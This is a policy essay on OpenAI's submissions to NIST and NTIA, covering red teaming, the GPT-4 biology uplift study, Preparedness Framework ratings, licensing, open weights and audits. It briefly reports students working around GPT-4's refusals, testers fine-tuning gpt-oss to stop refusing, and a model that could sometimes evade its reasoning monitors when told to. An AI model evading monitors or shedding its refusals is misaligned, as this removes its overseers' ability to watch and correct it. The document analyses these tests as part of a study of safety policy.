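OpenAI acknowledged the limits of red teaming, which *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had recommended four years earlier. Its outside experts see early versions of a model, before all the safeguards are in place, and later versions with them added. They can find problems that no standard test covers. But red teaming does not measure how likely a harmful output is or how severe the harm would be. It covers many risks in little depth, and its results go out of date as the product changes. OpenAI therefore used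 the findings as "seeds" for larger tests it could repeat on future models.

In a recent example, the biosecurity organization SecureBio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early version of OpenAI's newest flagship model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when the surrounding filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The testers caught a specific defect in time for OpenAI to fix it, but this provides little evidence of how likely an attack is.

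OpenAI compared several ways of showing where synthetic images, audio and video came from. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the media that software can detect. It may be harder to remove than other signals, but cropping or resizing can destroy it. The developer must also decide who gets the detector, since a public one would let forgers check whether they had removed the mark. A classifier is a model trained to recognize AI-made media. It works without the cooperation of the person sharing the file, but it misses some AI-made media and wrongly flags some media that AI didn't make.

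Signed metadata is a cryptographically secured record of a file's origin, attached to the file. OpenAI had just announced that it would use C2PA, a standard for such metadata, in its image generator DALL·E 3. The method is cheap, and a news publisher can use it to prove that a photograph is its own. But anyone can delete the record, and social media platforms commonly did so by default.

Even a good classifier can produce many false alarms. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that its classifier caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. If 100 of the 10,000 images on a website came from DALL·E 3 and the rest were real, the classifier would flag about 98 of the DALL·E images and up to 50 real ones, so as many as a third of its flags would be wrong.

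OpenAI's comment did not cover text. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had kept a working text watermark unreleased for about a year, partly because a survey suggested it would put off users.

### The GPT-4 biology study

OpenAI offered NIST its own experiment as an example of these principles, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone did five written tasks on the stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Experts from Gryphon Scientific graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.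 The biologists with access to GPT-4 got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students with access got the ordinary version and spent a good deal of time trying to get around its refusals.

With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 higher for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. The model did not save time or make the tasks seem easier.

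None of these differences was statistically significant after a correction for making many comparisons. A researcher who runs twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm even if there is no real effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests it falls from 5% to 0.5%. This also makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the company had tested nothing else.

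Matthew Walsh (2024) described the correction as the main objection to the study. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "needless and inappropriate" and said that OpenAI had underreported a significant result. Marcus is right that safety testers should worry about missing dangers, and OpenAI made the same point itself. With 25 people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects. But picking out total accuracy after seeing the results is what the correction is meant to prevent, so the study is not clear evidence of danger either.

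Even a significant result would not have shown that GPT-4 made an attack more likely, because participants only had to write plans, not make anything. The design also probably understated the model's help, since participants worked alone for at most five hours and GPT-4 could not browse the web or run code.

OpenAI described these results in two ways within eight weeks. On February 2 it told NIST that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", which was not large enough to be conclusive. On March 27 it told NTIA the study had concluded that GPT-4 "poses no significant marginal risk".

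The February wording is closer to the study, although even "at most" goes too far, because a small trial cannot rule out a larger effect. The March wording presents a failure to find a clear effect as a finding that there was no effect worth worrying about. The change is easy to miss because statisticians use "significant" for results that are unlikely to be chance, while most other people use it to mean "large". The researchers had concluded that GPT-4 may help experts get information about biological threats, and that the subject urgently needed more work. Their experiment did not establish that GPT-4 added little risk, though this is probably true, given how much of the difficulty of creating a biological threat lies in the laboratory work. The stronger wording helped OpenAI's argument to NTIA that existing models were not especially risky.

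### High and Critical: how the ratings changed

In 2024, OpenAI treated inconclusive evidence about biological risk as a reason for reassurance, but it no longer does. In July 2025 it gave ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, a High rating for biological and chemical capability. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first OpenAI product with that rating, which means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI said it applied the rating without definitive evidence that the tool could do this.

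OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way a few weeks later. Its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are also rated High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio found that Astra was highly capable in biology but not a distinct step change from earlier models.

The ratings come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, first published in December 2023. The original version covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with each rated Low, Medium, High or Critical. In March 2024 OpenAI told NTIA that it would not deploy a High or Critical model, or train a Critical one, unless safeguards could bring the risk down to Medium or lower.

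In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. The categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A rating now describes what a model can do, and OpenAI separately judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The revision also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had warned of this kind of competitive pressure in 2019.

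In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. A model can reach this level, as OpenAI defines it, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company added stricter isolation, encryption of the model's files and monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

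It is hard to tell whether this release broke OpenAI's 2024 promise. That promise allowed a Critical model if safeguards reduced the risk enough, and OpenAI may think they did. But the company no longer gives Medium ratings, so outsiders can't check the release against the old rule.

### What became of the AI Safety Institute

OpenAI discussed the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had recently set up within NIST, in both of its early 2024 comments. It hoped the institute would help lead further research on biological risk, and told NTIA that it strongly supported the institute's "voluntary innovation-friendly and science-first approach". In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release that December. The institute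 also published draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models in July 2024, but it is unclear whether OpenAI commented on it.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. OpenAI had supported the institute's voluntary agreements with companies, and the center kept them. The center is the closest NIST has come to the safety testbed OpenAI asked for in 2019, although it concentrates on national security and the original proposal was mainly about preventing accidents.

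## Licensing, audits, open weights and data centers: the NTIA requests

In June 2023 OpenAI told NTIA that it supported government licenses for the most capable future AI models. It wrote to the agency twice more, about open weights in March 2024 and about data centers that November, but did not mention licensing in either filing.

NTIA is an advisory body and does not make policy, as Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) points out. It could not have issued a license itself, and the White House or Congress would have had to act on anything OpenAI asked for.

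### What OpenAI did, supported and left open in 2023

Much of the June 2023 comment describes what OpenAI was already doing. It had published two "system cards", for DALL·E 2 and GPT-4, which explain how a new system behaves, what could go wrong and what the company has done about it. OpenAI preferred to describe the whole system because a model's risks also depend on usage rules, access controls and monitoring. It tested its models with red teaming and automated evaluations, and its usage policies banned harmful activities. OpenAI could warn, suspend or ban users who kept asking for forbidden content.

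A company that writes its own system card decides what to leave out. OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size, training data and computing power when it released the model. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton, responding to the same request, wrote that "pervasive opacity compromises accountability" in a response published by Stanford HAI (2023). They wanted the government to invest in public evaluations that included closed models. A company can also release a model without a card, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying that it was not a frontier model.

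OpenAI supported new rules only for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". Under registration, a developer would tell the government about a training run expected to produce such a model. Under licensing, the developer would need a permit to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. License holders might have to assess risks before deployment and protect the model with state-of-the-art security. OpenAI hedged most of these proposals with "could" and endorsed no particular bill.

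It also suggested licensing requirements for computing providers to enforce the rules. OpenAI gave no details, but a cloud company might have to check a developer's license before renting out a large cluster of chips. Officials can monitor a few large data centers much more easily than every team of programmers. The drawback is that cloud companies, including Microsoft, would control their own competitors' access to computing. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing.

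OpenAI was vaguer about third-party assessment, which it said "may be increasingly valuable". Although *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had proposed a task force on auditing in 2020, OpenAI still left open how to choose assessors with the right skills and incentives, what standard they should apply, and how to deal with systems that change after the assessment. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, and a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

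Even so, OpenAI was more receptive to regulation than most companies. Imbue, an AI company that analyzed the comments, found that corporations generally pushed for self-regulation and wanted any government rules to be as narrow as possible.

### Altman's testimony and two research papers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. He also proposed a new US or global agency, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023), and requirements for independent audits, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for AI to be regulated*. OpenAI's comment four weeks later proposed no agency and treated audits as an open question.

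Altman also preferred to set the threshold by what a model can do rather than by how much computing power it uses, whereas the comment called OpenAI's "unique scale of computing resources" a promising basis for extra obligations. Computing power is only a rough proxy for danger, but officials can measure it in advance. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it is trained, so an agency that licenses training would have to rely on computing power or on forecasts.

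*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had covered the same problems in more detail. Two of its 21 authors, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI. The paper considered harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It proposed testing whether a model is capable of such harm and, separately, whether it is inclined to cause it. Developers would test smaller models before a big training run, test again at intervals during the run, and delay or pause if the results were worrying. Outside auditors would also check the model, although Shevlane and colleagues admitted that few such auditors existed. In a mature system, a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator.

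*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, is the closest match to the NTIA comment. It justifies licensing by pointing to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. OpenAI's comment gives the same four examples in the same order, in a nearly identical sentence. Four of the paper's 24 authors list OpenAI as an affiliation: Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield. A fifth, Yonadav Shavit, worked on it as an OpenAI contractor. The comment is unsigned, but whoever drafted it was very probably working with this group or from its text.

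Anderljung and colleagues are more cautious than OpenAI about what to license. They begin with a license to deploy a model widely, as with a new drug, and then argue that a license to develop one may also be needed, since thieves could steal a model before its release. OpenAI began with a license to create models. Anderljung and colleagues also discuss the risks of licensing at length. It could concentrate power in the companies that hold licenses, governments could abuse it, and regulators who depend on industry for expertise could end up serving industry. OpenAI told NTIA only that new rules should leave everyone able to "fairly compete and innovate".

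### Would licensing protect OpenAI from competition?

Senator Dick Durbin found it odd that large companies were pleading for regulation, and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Many critics said OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out. A company with lawyers, a safety team and Microsoft's backing can absorb the cost of a license application, while a startup may not be able to. The leading companies would also help write the standards, because they know the most about the technology.

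The usual reply is that small developers would be exempt, and OpenAI's wording supports this. A company catching up with GPT-4 might not have needed a license if GPT-4 counted as shown to be safe, so the burden would have fallen mainly on the leading developers. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested subsidies to help smaller organizations comply.

I think this answers the complaint about small companies but not the one about competition. A challenger would need a license as soon as it tried to overtake the leaders, and would have to meet standards they had helped to shape. It is also unclear whether evidence about one company's model would show that another's was safe. GPT-4's safety depended partly on OpenAI's monitoring, which a competitor releasing open weights could not copy. Still, a rule that favors incumbents can be worth having if the danger is large enough. In 2023 there was little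 evidence about how dangerous the next models would be.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe added to the suspicion. On June 20, 2023, eight days after the NTIA comment, TIME reported that the company had pressed European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In a 2022 paper for those officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. In May 2023, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he took this back within days.

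The two positions are compatible, since current models could be fairly safe and future ones dangerous. But OpenAI was supporting strict rules for products it had not built while resisting them for products it was selling. The rules it supported in the NTIA comment would have cost it little in the short run.

### What NTIA recommended on accountability

NTIA published its conclusions in the *AI Accountability Policy Report* on March 27, 2024. The strongest of its eight recommendations is that agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems where needed, in some cases before release. Others include guidelines for auditors and federal registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits. Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, compared the audits to financial audits of public companies, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*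 (2024).

NTIA did not recommend requiring a license to build models, though mandatory certification before release could work much like one. It also looked mainly at how people use AI, for example where it affects rights or safety, while OpenAI had asked for rules based on how capable a model is.

NTIA took a firmer position on audits than OpenAI had, and some groups thought it was too firm. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected that companies would hire auditors and lawyers instead of engineers. Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. The comparison with finance is also weaker than it looks, because AI auditors had no equivalent of the agreed accounting rules that financial auditors check against.

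### Open weights in 2024

OpenAI filed its comment on open weights on the day that report came out. President Biden had directed the Commerce Department by executive order to study open-weight models, and NTIA published its request for comment in February (Federal Register, 2024).

OpenAI argued that the country needs both open releases and access through a company's own service. Open weights let academics study a model's internals, people run it on their own devices and developers adapt it. A company that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse and stop it. OpenAI cited its work with Microsoft to shut out state-backed hackers who had been using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

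OpenAI's central proposal was that developers of models costing "hundreds of millions of dollars or more" should assess the potential for catastrophe, and reduce any high risk before release, whether or not they publish the weights. It said nobody should expect such assessments of cheaper models, which were unlikely to be that dangerous. A hypothetical $2 million assessment would take 1% of the budget for a $200 million model but 40% for a $5 million one, and would deter many small developers.

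A rule that exempts cheap models works less well as capable models get cheaper. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. It built its R1 reasoning model on V3 and released the weights in January 2025. Lehane judged R1 "at best on par with several US models", which is close enough to the frontier to be a problem for such a rule. OpenAI had expected some progress in modifying small models, but apparently not this much.

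For open weights, OpenAI added that developers should test what the model could do after a hostile user modified it, for example by training it further on dangerous material. Safeguards around the model would offer little protection against such a user. If a future model were very dangerous, the developer might have to help make society more resilient before releasing it. For example, power companies could get early access to the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, and health agencies could get better at spotting new outbreaks. OpenAI compared this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until it is fixed.

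I find the case for resilience persuasive, since dangerous abilities will probably spread whatever any one company does. But while a software patch can take days, improving a public health system takes years, and most of the people paying for the improvements would not be profiting from the model. OpenAI did not say how long a developer should wait or who would decide that society was ready.

OpenAI also changed its position on who should be responsible for safety. In 2023 it had supported a government permit with conditions. In the 2024 filing it expected developers to assess their own models, proposed no penalty for those that did not, and praised the government's voluntary approach. But on the day of the filing, David Robinson, OpenAI's head of policy planning, said at an NTIA event that widespread foundation models need a regulatory framework similar to those for nuclear reactors and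 home energy appliances, according to Communications Daily (2024). It is unclear which kind of framework he wanted, since reactors need a license while appliances mostly have to meet a standard.

NTIA received 332 comments and published its response on July 30, 2024. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence and keep the option of restricting some models later. This suited OpenAI and everyone else who opposed immediate restrictions. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after models with dangerous abilities were already out, which is a serious problem because nobody can recall open weights once they are released.

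OpenAI applied its own advice in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They found that even this version did not reach the High level of the Preparedness Framework, and that it added little to what existing open models could do in biology. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method. OpenAI had recommended this kind of test, which is much better than testing the model as released. But the company made the final decision itself, and attackers can apply better training methods to the same weights for years.

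### Data centers and the China argument

In its November 2024 filing, OpenAI reported that building and running a 5-gigawatt data center could create or support about 40,000 jobs and add $17 billion to $20 billion to a state's GDP. Such a center would use about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. The job estimates ranged from 32,000 in West Virginia to more than 48,000 in Texas. OpenAI also said AI might need 100 gigawatts by 2030, an eighth of peak demand on the US grid at the time. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but transmission lines can take ten or more.

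OpenAI commissioned the job estimates, and they are probably too high. They include jobs in restaurants and shops, and OpenAI does not separate temporary construction work from permanent jobs in the letter. It also warns there that the country could be short of up to 400,000 trade workers. If so, many of the electricians on a new site would come from other projects, and employment would rise by less than 40,000.

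The other main argument was about China. OpenAI said in its letter that an estimated $175 billion in global infrastructure funds would go either to projects backed by the US or to projects backed by China, and that "There is no third option." But investors could also build data centers in Europe or the Gulf without Chinese backing, or put the money into something else. The sum is also small next to the $2 trillion or more that OpenAI, citing Nvidia, expected data centers to need for AI upgrades over a decade. Faster permits and better transmission may well be good policy, but the case for them does not depend on a choice between US and Chinese projects.

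The letter mentions audits only as a way to verify a data center's security, and does not cover outside checks of the models that would run there.

### From licenses to voluntary audits

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to take precautions against catastrophic harm and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors every year. These requirements resembled what OpenAI had told NTIA that developers should do, except that they were compulsory. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

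In March 2025 Lehane asked the White House for a voluntary federal scheme for AI companies. Those that joined would share information about their models with the government, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. In return, they would get help with security threats and protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. The example given of such rules was SB 1047, which had never become law. Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year. He told a reporter that "part of the incentive" should be not having to "go through the state stuff", according to Insurance Journal.

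There is a reasonable case for one national rule, since fifty different ones would be expensive to follow and a model sold in one state is generally available in all of them. But Lehane proposed to remove state requirements without replacing them with a federal one. A developer could stay out of the voluntary scheme, and one that joined would face no stated penalty for a bad test result. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

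Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and stressed that regulation should not slow down American AI, according to Fortune (2025). The Washington Post reported that he called a requirement for government approval before release "disastrous" for the country's lead, although he had suggested a very similar requirement two years earlier.

OpenAI had already dropped licensing from its filings by March 2024, so a new president and competition from DeepSeek may explain the sharper tone but not the whole change. Staff departures may also have contributed, since Leung, Kokotajlo, O'Keefe and Brundage had all left by the end of 2024. The departures are at best part of the explanation, because Brundage was still at OpenAI when it filed its comment on open weights.

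Outside assessment has lasted longer than licensing. OpenAI's policy in 2026 combines its own release standards with checks it has agreed to. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. The same month, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These four outside organizations can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements partly answer the 2023 question of who should assess the models, though OpenAI still has a say in what gets checked because each assessor works within a scope agreed with the company.

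On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, had made a voluntary commitment to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.
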